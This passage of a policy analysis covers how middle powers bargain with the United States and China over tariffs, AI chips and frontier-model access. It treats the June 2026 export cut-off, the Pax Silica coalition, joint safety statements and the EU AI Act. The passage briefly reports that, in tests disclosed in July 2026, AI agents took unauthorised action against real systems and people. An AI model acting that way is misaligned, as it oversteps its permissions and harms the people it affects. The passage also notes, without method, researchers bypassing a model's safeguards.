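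This could mean that size, or bargaining as a bloc, protected the EU from the costliest demands. But the EU also had more to offer besides money. South Korea already had a free trade agreement with the United States, so it had few tariffs left to cut, which may be why Washington asked it for money instead. Japan and South Korea also rely on American troops more directly than most EU members do.

Control of a scarce input seems to have helped China more than economic size alone helped the EU. China could cause immediate damage by withholding rare earths, and it did not need American protection. Taiwan shows why not needing protection matters. It dominates AI chipmaking but relies on the United States for its defence, and in January 2026 it agreed to a 15% tariff and $250 billion of investment by its companies.

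The comparison cannot separate these causes. The EU is the only full bloc in it, but is also the largest partner and one of the richest. China is both the main supplier of rare earths and a military rival of the United States. Britain got a 10% rate and the EU got 15%, but this doesn't show what a country gains by leaving a bloc, because the formula had given Britain a lower rate before it negotiated anything. A fair test would need similar countries that faced the same demands, with some negotiating together and some alone, and the tariff talks did not include such a group.

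## How states have bargained for access to chips and frontier models

While the United States negotiated tariffs, it was also deciding who abroad could buy the best AI chips and use the best models. It first published a rule covering every country, then turned to separate deals and a coalition that it led.

### The tier rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen close allies in Tier 1 could buy almost freely, while countries in Tier 3, including China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. Most other countries were in Tier 2. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Approved American cloud companies had separate, larger allowances.

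The rule set common terms within each tier, and every government could see what it would have to do to get better treatment. But it also divided the EU, with ten members in Tier 1 and seventeen in Tier 2. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes this as a split between western Europe and much of the east. Poland and Portugal therefore had a reason to ask Washington on their own to move them to Tier 1. Even allies in Tier 1 were uneasy. David Smith, an expert on US politics quoted in Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026), attributes this to limits on what they could do with the chips, including in ordinary business.

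The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it. This ended the Tier 1 status South Korea had obtained, which *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) counts as partial protection against coming controls. Other states lost a public standard for judging the offers they received.

### Chip deals in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were both in Tier 2 and did better under separate deals. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in the city that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. According to press reports, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's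 best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

Over three years that would be 1.5 million chips, thirty times the basic Tier 2 allowance. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because under the old rule American companies could have used their own allowances to build in the UAE. G42's share alone would still be about six times the basic allowance.

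The United States did not issue the first licences under the deal until the autumn, after pressing the UAE for firm investments. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Saudi Arabia had pledged in May to invest $600 billion in the United States, and raised this to almost $1 trillion the same month Humain got its licence.

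Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese holdings. These concessions made it a more acceptable customer but weakened the UAE's outside option in later talks.

The two Gulf states are close substitutes as hosts, so in theory they could have gained by agreeing on common terms. They negotiated separately, and nobody can tell what a joint approach would have won. Neither deal is fully public, so outsiders don't know the exact quotas, the security conditions, or whether the United States promised to keep supplying chips if its policy changed.

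### Exporting complete AI systems

In July 2025, a US executive order created a programme to export what the administration calls the "full AI technology stack". Groups of American companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular uses. The government selects packages and can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

A buyer with few experts can manage one package more easily than a dozen contracts, and official finance can make the package cheaper. But a country that buys every layer from American companies has more to replace if its relations with Washington break down. It would keep a better outside option if the contract let it run another developer's models on the same hardware.

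The programme also gives the United States a reason to be a reliable supplier. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, told a summit in India that the United States would help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. Kerry argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the administration undermined its own export strategy when it cut off foreign users four months later.

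### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that eight countries attended the first meeting and that all but the UAE and the Netherlands signed the declaration. That makes Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea the first partners, although VOA (2026) does not list Britain. The UAE and the Netherlands joined later.

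Pax Silica's founding declaration calls for joint investment and action against unfair trade practices, according to Evertiq's *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). Members also pledged to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure their customers. The declaration mainly targeted dependence on China, but by June 2026 several members had begun to worry about dependence on the United States.

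On 25 June, 35 countries signed a further declaration, which encourages governments to treat AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict. The National reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, also announced a "Pax Pass" to speed up shipments of AI supply-chain goods through Panama. This was a concrete benefit, but mainly for states that export such goods. At the time, American export controls kept these governments from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Helberg did not respond to questions about this. Another State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technology were compatible, and that the coalition was built on that understanding.

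The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

The full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". It promises working groups, and the State Department has proposed five:

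- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- supply chains
- secure trading hubs
- AI security

The declaration contains very little on access. Its preamble recognises the importance of promoting "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but it guarantees no chips or models. It doesn't require a government to give notice before cutting off a partner, and it has no procedure for disputes. The partners' duties are just as loose, since they agree to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" rather than a common set of export controls. This fits Thompson and Verdier's prediction that a common text will require little of its members while the leading power obtains more demanding commitments through separate deals.

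Washington remained free to set the important rules alone. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, reports that on the day the countries signed the declaration, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop China-based companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Host countries could therefore lose Chinese customers whether or not they had signed.

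### The cut-off of June 2026

Bargaining over models has involved companies more directly than bargaining over chips has. In early April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Most governments were not included. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that at first only American organisations could take part.

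On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, in over fifteen countries. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives a secondhand list of fourteen of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Membership of the Pax Silica coalition was evidently not a condition of access, since seven of the fourteen are not named individually on The National's list of members from later that month. Four of those seven belong to the EU, which is on the list.

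A week later, Anthropic released two newer models. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and that it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

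The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, apparently including Mythos Preview. The foreign organisations in Glasswing therefore lost access to Mythos Preview's successor, but not to Mythos Preview itself, which they had been offered on 2 June.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Foreign governments had even less information than Anthropic for judging whether the danger was real.

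Allies criticised the order but did not respond as a bloc. President Emmanuel Macron called it in some respects "strictly nationalist", and the French government announced it would adopt an AI model based on technology from the French company Mistral. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be at fault if they didn't learn from the episode and diversify. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that Britain and Belgium also voiced concern. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke of a wake-up call for Europe. But the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said both sides would gain if Europe used the best models. The governments mostly talked about building alternatives, which would take years, rather than withholding anything American developers needed immediately.

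The G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June. Several delegates asked the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The leaders were still discussing the idea on the last day and disclosed few details, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme could have been a divide-and-conquer offer, because each government would have had a reason to seek a place on the list, and those that got one would have had less reason to press for a rule protecting everyone.

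American organisations got their access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still talking to the government about when other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could use Mythos 5.

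Anthropic made concessions in these negotiations. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the US government early access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse, staff for joint research and substantial computing power. Foreign governments got no comparable promises, although the talks determined when their hospitals and companies could use the models again.

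*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Washington later dropped that restriction too.

### Whether access deals bind a leading power

The table summarises the main arrangements.

| Partner | What it gave | What it got | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Sites, power, investment in American data centres, tighter security rules | A reported 500,000 chips a year, mostly for American companies; a licence for G42 | Exact quota, security conditions, any promise of future supply |
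| Saudi Arabia | Investment pledges and data-centre sites | A licence for Humain to buy up to 35,000 chips | Security conditions and the size of later allocations |
| Pax Silica partners | Cooperation on supply chains and protecting technology | Joint projects and a place in working groups | Whether membership improves access to chips or models |
| Foreign organisations in Glasswing | Security measures, and work on finding and fixing flaws | An offer of access to Mythos Preview | Full list of members and the terms of their contracts |

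Being an American ally did not protect a state from the cut-off. The order treated Japan and Britain, which have defence treaties with the United States, the same as American adversaries. By then the administration had cleared Nvidia's powerful H200 chip for sale to a limited number of Chinese companies, so in one respect China fared better than American allies.

However, the cut-off is weak evidence of whether a leading power keeps its promises, because no government is known to have had an American guarantee of access to these models. It may also be weaker evidence of Washington's attitude to allies than many European politicians assumed. AI Frontiers suggests that the US government may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were the tool available.

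In other cases the United States made actual promises, and its record of keeping them is mixed. In 2023 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix indefinite permission to send American equipment to their chip factories in China. In August 2025 it announced that this permission would end, and it later began granting approvals for one year at a time instead. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement it had signed with Britain three months earlier, because it was unhappy with the progress of wider trade talks. The UAE did receive licences for chips, but months late and after further demands.

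These cases suggest that a deal is only as secure as the leading power's reasons to keep it. Macron made this argument at the G7, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Lost sales may have influenced the reversal, but American interests offer a simpler explanation, because the order also barred foreign employees whom American developers need. For that reason, AI Frontiers correctly predicted on 19 June that access would return. The timing does not show whether foreign protests made any difference.

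The security of a state's access also depends on what it has bought. A developer can end access to a model on its own servers within hours, whereas chips in Abu Dhabi would stay there after a dispute, although Washington could stop further deliveries. American companies would also lose the use of their own chips there if the UAE retaliated. A state that wants secure access might therefore do better to ask for hardware on its territory, or a copy of a model in a secure local data centre, than for a longer contract. Developers would resist providing a copy because it would be easier to steal.

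A bloc could ask for things that single states have not obtained, such as a minimum notice period or a rule that members lose access only if American customers do. The second rule would not have helped in June, when Anthropic shut out Americans too, but it would have kept American organisations from getting Mythos 5 back first. Neither rule would stop a determined American government, but breaking a promise to twenty states should do it more harm than breaking a promise to one.

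### Chinese models as an outside option

China's main offer is open-weight models. A ministry that has downloaded one can keep running it even if the developer or the Chinese government later objects. Such models are therefore good protection against the particular risk that the cut-off exposed.

Suppose a health service gains 10 a year from an American model and 8 from an open-weight model on its own servers, and would lose 20 if access to the American model were suddenly cut off. The American model is better only if the yearly risk of a cut-off is below 10%. Suppose the service can also keep the open-weight model ready as a reserve for 0.5 a year, which reduces the loss from a cut-off to 4. At a 10% risk, it gains 9.1 a year on average by using the American model with the reserve, compared with 8 from either model alone. The reserve also means the service has less to lose if its talks with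 the American developer break down.

How much this improves a state's bargaining position depends on what it needs. AI Frontiers points out that many businesses already prefer cheaper Chinese models because they are good enough for the task. Chinese models are a poorer substitute for American ones in cyber defence. Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in the Amazon report, but Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A government therefore has less leverage over Washington if it wants AI to protect its power grid than if it wants to automate its paperwork.

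China is a weaker alternative for hardware. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, but soon withdrew the remarks about Huawei. Most states that want to run Chinese models on a large scale still need American chips, so they remain partly dependent on Washington.

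China's offer could also become less generous. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) explains that China was behind in both chips and models, so it could not realistically restrict exports and had good reason to win customers with low prices and open releases. If its models caught up, or if misuse became too dangerous, China might publish fewer models. States that had already downloaded a model would keep it, but it would gradually fall behind newer ones.

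### South Korea, Singapore and India

A state can benefit from an outside option without ever saying whether it would take it. Tran studies "technological swing states", which benefit from keeping both leading powers unsure of their plans. These states have considerable technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on others. Tran argues that the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's capabilities or promises because AI systems are so hard to inspect. Both therefore need certificates, audits and common standards, and a swing state that both trust can gain influence by providing them.

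Tran selected South Korea, Singapore and India because they are technologically capable, are exposed to the rivalry between the United States and China, and pursue different strategies. Tran traces how each country's policy developed and uses ideas from network theory to describe the country's position, without measuring it.

**South Korea** delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for its defence. After Washington restricted exports of chip equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers for its companies' factories there. Tran considers the waivers useful mainly because they let the companies put off investments worth billions of dollars until they knew more.

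**Singapore** cooperates with different powers on different subjects. It has many undersea cables and large data centres, and in 2019 it published a framework for governing AI that companies elsewhere have used as a model. Because its strengths are in software and regulation, it can change partners more easily than a country with chip factories.

**India** tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the 2023 G20 summit of large economies, it moved the discussion of AI from security towards development. It works with the United States, Japan and Australia, and presents itself as a voice for poorer countries.

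The study is better at describing these strategies than at showing that they work. It covers one country per strategy, includes no case in which ambiguity failed, and does not compare the terms these countries received with those of states that chose a side early. Its evidence on Singapore and India concerns influence over rules and standards more than access to chips or models. Tran acknowledges that the selection is narrow, leaving out the EU and the UAE among others, and does not claim that the three governments followed a deliberate plan.

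All three later signed the San Francisco Declaration, which leaves them room for ambiguity because it never names China and requires little of them. They will have less room if Washington enforces its new rule on Chinese companies in foreign data centres or insists that Pax Silica members leave Chinese-led organisations.

Ambiguity that helps a single state can damage a bloc, because a government that hides its intentions from Washington and Beijing usually leaves its partners unsure of them too. In the earlier example of a three-state bloc, each member gains 6 if the bloc holds and nothing if it breaks. Suppose the leading power offers each member a separate deal worth 3. If a member thinks each partner is 80% likely to stay, the chance that both stay is 64%, so staying is worth 3.84 on average and the member refuses the offer. If it thinks each is only 70% likely to stay, staying is worth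 2.94 and it accepts. A small increase in doubt can therefore break up the bloc, even though every member would gain more if it held.

Each member creates this doubt for its own benefit but shares the damage with the others. They could reduce the problem by telling one another privately what would make them leave, although, judging by the models of hidden costs, they would be tempted to exaggerate. If the bloc needs only two of its three members, loyalty is worth 5.46 even when each partner is 70% likely to stay, because there is a 91% chance that at least one does.

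## Joint initiatives on AI limits and the strategies analysts recommend

Most AI bargaining in 2025 and 2026 was about access to chips and models. In the autumn of 2026, non-leading states also began jointly calling for limits on the most capable systems, while the United States and China started discussing the dangers with each other.

### Two public statements

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

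- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

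The first 22 signatories represented twenty countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). France is not on the list, although President Macron made a similar proposal when he met Pope Leo XIV in Paris, according to Taralej's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*. The United States, China and Britain did not sign either (Hindustan Times, 2026). Among the states that control parts of the chip supply chain, the Netherlands signed but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not. The list stayed open, and more than 30 leaders had signed by late October.

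The signatories want mandatory testing, but the text does not specify who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that refused. They also did not promise to withhold markets, chips or data-centre sites from anyone. They therefore aren't a bloc in the sense of the earlier models, which may be why such different governments could sign. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to both the American and the Chinese AI organisations and did not have to choose between them to sign. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action", but also as a promising sign that these states are building the networks they need to coordinate.

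Macron organised a second statement, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, and all but France had signed the first in September. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports that ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Its list includes neither Google nor any Chinese company.

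The developers promised to publish their models' known risks, keep a way to shut the models down and let qualified outsiders evaluate them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part, but their countries are not among the six signatories. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

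The Paris group dealt directly with developers, so it did not need Washington's consent. This can work for safety tests, which a company can run on its own authority. It would not work as well for guaranteed access, because the June cut-off showed that the US government can overrule a company's promises to foreign customers.

### What Washington and Beijing arranged

President Xi met President Trump in Washington three days after the September statement. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the channel had no start date and the two governments had not specified which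 incidents would trigger it or what they would tell each other.

Trump also ruled out slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he did not want to open American AI to China and said the United States was ahead by a year or more. Other governments cannot easily check the size of that lead, and Washington has a reason to exaggerate it, since a long lead would make American models more valuable and Chinese ones a weaker alternative.

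The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This broader agreement is less certain, because the same article says the leaders agreed to maintain their trade truce, which Reuters described as still undecided.

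There is little sign that other states influenced any of this. Bessent had already pressed for the incident channel in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials, so the two governments were probably discussing it before the September statement appeared. The statement and the channel may also both have been responses to disclosures in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The signatories wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, but the White House announced a channel for only the United States and China.

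They made no progress toward an international institution either. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Public pressure may have made a bilateral channel easier to defend at home, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

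The two powers have not yet presented a joint text for other states to sign, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1967. Their dialogue, in which other states have no part, could still lead to one.

### The United Nations

The institution the signatories want would add to a modest UN process. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a government. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has welcomed the idea of a stronger institution, but governments would have to negotiate its powers and the thresholds for triggering a meeting.

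The UN gives these states less leverage than it did in 1968, when the superpowers wanted the General Assembly to endorse their Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States now opposes global AI rules altogether, and nobody has asked the Assembly for an endorsement it could withhold to win concessions. States could still use the UN to agree on definitions and tests among themselves. Britain plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, and Geneva will host an international AI summit that June.

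### Europe's power to exclude a model

The EU already has a legal power to keep a model off a large market, which neither statement provides. Under its AI Act, the European AI Office can demand information from developers, test models itself, and require developers to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. Schwab and colleagues found no other evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied that could act on its own findings. The Act also requires developers to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents if their models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

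As with tariffs, Washington cannot easily get around this power by offering one member state a separate deal. But using it would also hurt Europeans. European governments objected in June when they lost access to two models for less than three weeks, so a developer might doubt that Brussels would ever order a withdrawal. The AI Office is also short of resources, and the detailed code of practice for developers binds only companies that sign it.

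Experts disagree about whether EU rules make models safer elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Christoph for the view that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and simply give Europeans more documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would be too expensive.

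The value of joint bargaining can depend on whether complying with a rule has a fixed cost or a cost for each market. Suppose a developer earns profits of 8, 7 and 6 in three markets, and a testing programme costs 12 however many markets require it. No state could impose the programme alone, because leaving that one market would be cheaper for the developer. Any two states could impose it together, so a group of three would still succeed if one dropped out. If the rules only required paperwork costing 2 per market, each state could insist on it alone and a bloc would add nothing.

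The example assumes that leaving a market costs the developer all its profits there. If computing power is scarce, the developer can use the freed capacity to serve other customers. If it recovered two-thirds of the lost profits this way, leaving all three markets would cost it only 7, and it would refuse to spend 12 on testing. States outside the group also have a reason not to join, because they would get the safer model without risking their access to it.

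### How far existing rules align

A group that made market access conditional on safety would need common rules. To see how close non-leading states are to having them, Schwab and colleagues recorded what each of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills required on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

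Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions cover all four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions. Eight of the jurisdictions were among the first signatories of the September statement. The table compares their rules with what they signed.

| Signatory | Binding duty on developers to test models | Reporting of serious incidents |
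|---|---|---|
| EU, including Germany | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Binding on developers |
| Australia | No, most testing rules cover government use | Guidance only |
| Canada | No, a government institute tests models by agreement | No duty |
| Kenya | Only in a bill that has not passed | A planned channel |
| Singapore | No, the government publishes test methods | Recommended above a threshold not yet set |
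| South Africa | No | No duty |
| UAE | No, guidance only | No duty |

Most of these governments therefore called for mandatory testing without requiring it at home. That makes their commitment less credible to a developer, but it also leaves them few conflicting laws to repeal. The EU would have to change almost nothing to accept a common text based on its own rules, while South Africa would have to start from scratch.

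Even states with binding rules differ in detail. South Korea, which did not sign, is the only other jurisdiction that legally requires developers to test their models. Its requirement covers only state-of-the-art models that pose a severe risk and meet a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally count as a systemic risk in the EU but not in South Korea. Prohibitions differ more widely. On loss of control, an Australian state's framework limits self-replication, while India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. Only one of the twenty jurisdictions prohibits AI from helping people build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none prohibits offensive cyber capabilities, even though calls for international limits often cite these dangers.

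The study measures what rules require on paper, so it can understate their force. A Japanese interviewee said that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order, although Japan has no binding law in these areas. The study also leaves out military rules and bases its categories partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU scores so well.

An easier first step would be to connect existing bodies. Eleven jurisdictions have an institute that evaluates AI, but most can only give advice. Schwab and colleagues suggest that other states could send their records of serious incidents to the European AI Office, which can act on them. But the partner with more resources tends to set the agenda.

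### What strategy papers can show

The remaining evidence is the judgement of analysts who advise these governments. They know how ministries work and can notice options and obstacles that formal models leave out. But governments have not yet tried most of what the analysts recommend, so nobody can compare the results. The analysts also rely on the same few events, above all the June cut-off, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

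The most useful question about each recommendation is what it assumes, because governments can check some of the assumptions themselves. Leicht's changing views are an example. In February, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI rather than building it. In June, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argued that sceptics had been too quick to dismiss the idea of middle powers building their own frontier model. By then, events had weakened the assumption that Washington would be a reliable supplier.

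**Carnegie's four scenarios.** In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argue that the best strategy depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
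| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, the United States can restrict access to its best systems and has strong reasons to do so. A state's best hope is then to control something in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without. According to the Carnegie paper, such a position is valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. When frontier systems offer little advantage over open models, the open models give a state a strong alternative, so it has little need to join a bloc to secure access.

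**Chatham House** is more willing to recommend alignment with one leading power, provided states sign agreements that specify both sides' obligations, guarantee access and list the conditions for suspending it. It advises states to ask for concessions when they align, while they still have something to offer, and to keep enough technical skill at home to leave if the terms get worse. It also sees a role for blocs, but expects small groups, such as the Gulf or Nordic states, to coordinate more easily than large ones. It is pessimistic about worldwide coordination. Schwab and colleagues cite another Chatham House paper, by Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), which argues that this will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

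**Brookings** wants Europe, Japan, South Korea and others to pool work that requires scale, such as large training runs and testing, while each keeps control of its own applications. Members would create demand by committing to buy from one another for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where a supplier's legal jurisdiction can matter more than its price. Brookings expects Washington to respond with licence conditions on chips or pressure through security ties, so it recommends stockpiles and software that can move between suppliers. Independence remains distant, since even Japan's Noetra project, which aims for it, will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

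**ECFR's club** would also begin with joint research and shared computing power. The EU would let partners such as Britain and Canada use its planned AI computing sites in return for money and access to theirs. ECFR hopes that new technical approaches will make the frontier cheaper to reach. The club would leave joint regulation until later.

Leicht prefers leverage and secure access deals that make American companies depend on the rest of the world. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* explains that what a state needs to offer depends on the leading powers' own plans. A partner must be indispensable and able to prevent leaks if those powers treat AI as a weapon, but mostly needs money if they treat it more like oil. *The Moonshot* adds a joint frontier project led by the EU, Canada and Australia as a fallback if deals fail.

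**Conditional market access.** In a commentary summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argue that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members should use their joint market power to admit only models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. They consider companies' voluntary promises inadequate. None of the four large non-EU economies they name first was among the original signatories in September.

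### Disagreements about facts

Some of these disputes are about how the technology and its market work, so evidence could settle them.

The size of the frontier premium, the advantage of the best AI systems over those just behind them, matters most. *The Moonshot* considers a scenario in which the best systems bring decisive military and economic power, leaving states without one at the mercy of those that have one. Brookings points out that near-frontier Chinese models are almost free, which makes it hard to justify spending heavily on another general-purpose model. Both could be right, since Chinese models are a poorer substitute for frontier systems in cyber defence than in office work.

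Analysts also disagree about whether a coalition could build a frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme et al., 2025) says that it could, and that building one is essential for protecting members' sovereignty. Chatham House says that the EU will not become a frontier leader. Leicht thinks willing states plausibly have the energy, talent and money, but only if they commit fully. Even the narrower industrial programme that Brookings proposes would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions.

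A third factual question is how badly developers need foreign customers. LaForge and Orr's plan depends on developers fearing the loss of these markets. Leicht argues that chips are too scarce for developers to chase new buyers, which suggests they might not fear it. This could change quickly if more chips became available, so a market-access bloc that failed in 2026 might succeed a few years later.

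### Disagreements about bargaining

Analysts who agreed on all these facts could still give different advice, because they expect governments to react differently to pressure.

**Threatening to withhold supplies.** Carnegie and Leicht want states to gain leverage over the supply chain. Brookings says that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their chip-making equipment and memory chips to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. The two positions are closer than they look, since Washington will take account of a chokepoint even if nobody mentions it. But allies cannot coordinate around an unspoken threat, and Washington may doubt that they would act together.

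The detailed agreements Chatham House recommends are worth most if the leading power cares about breaking its word. Leicht doubts that economic interests can bind the current American administration. The research group Forethought discusses a deal in which allies supply chips in return for frontier access, but warns that the United States might no longer need the chips once it had superintelligence. Its remedy is for allies to hold "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. These would give allies leverage, but a government confident of its lead would be unlikely to accept them, and activating one by mistake could start a war. Delivering chips in small batches as access continues would be much safer, though it would stop working if the United States no longer needed new ones.

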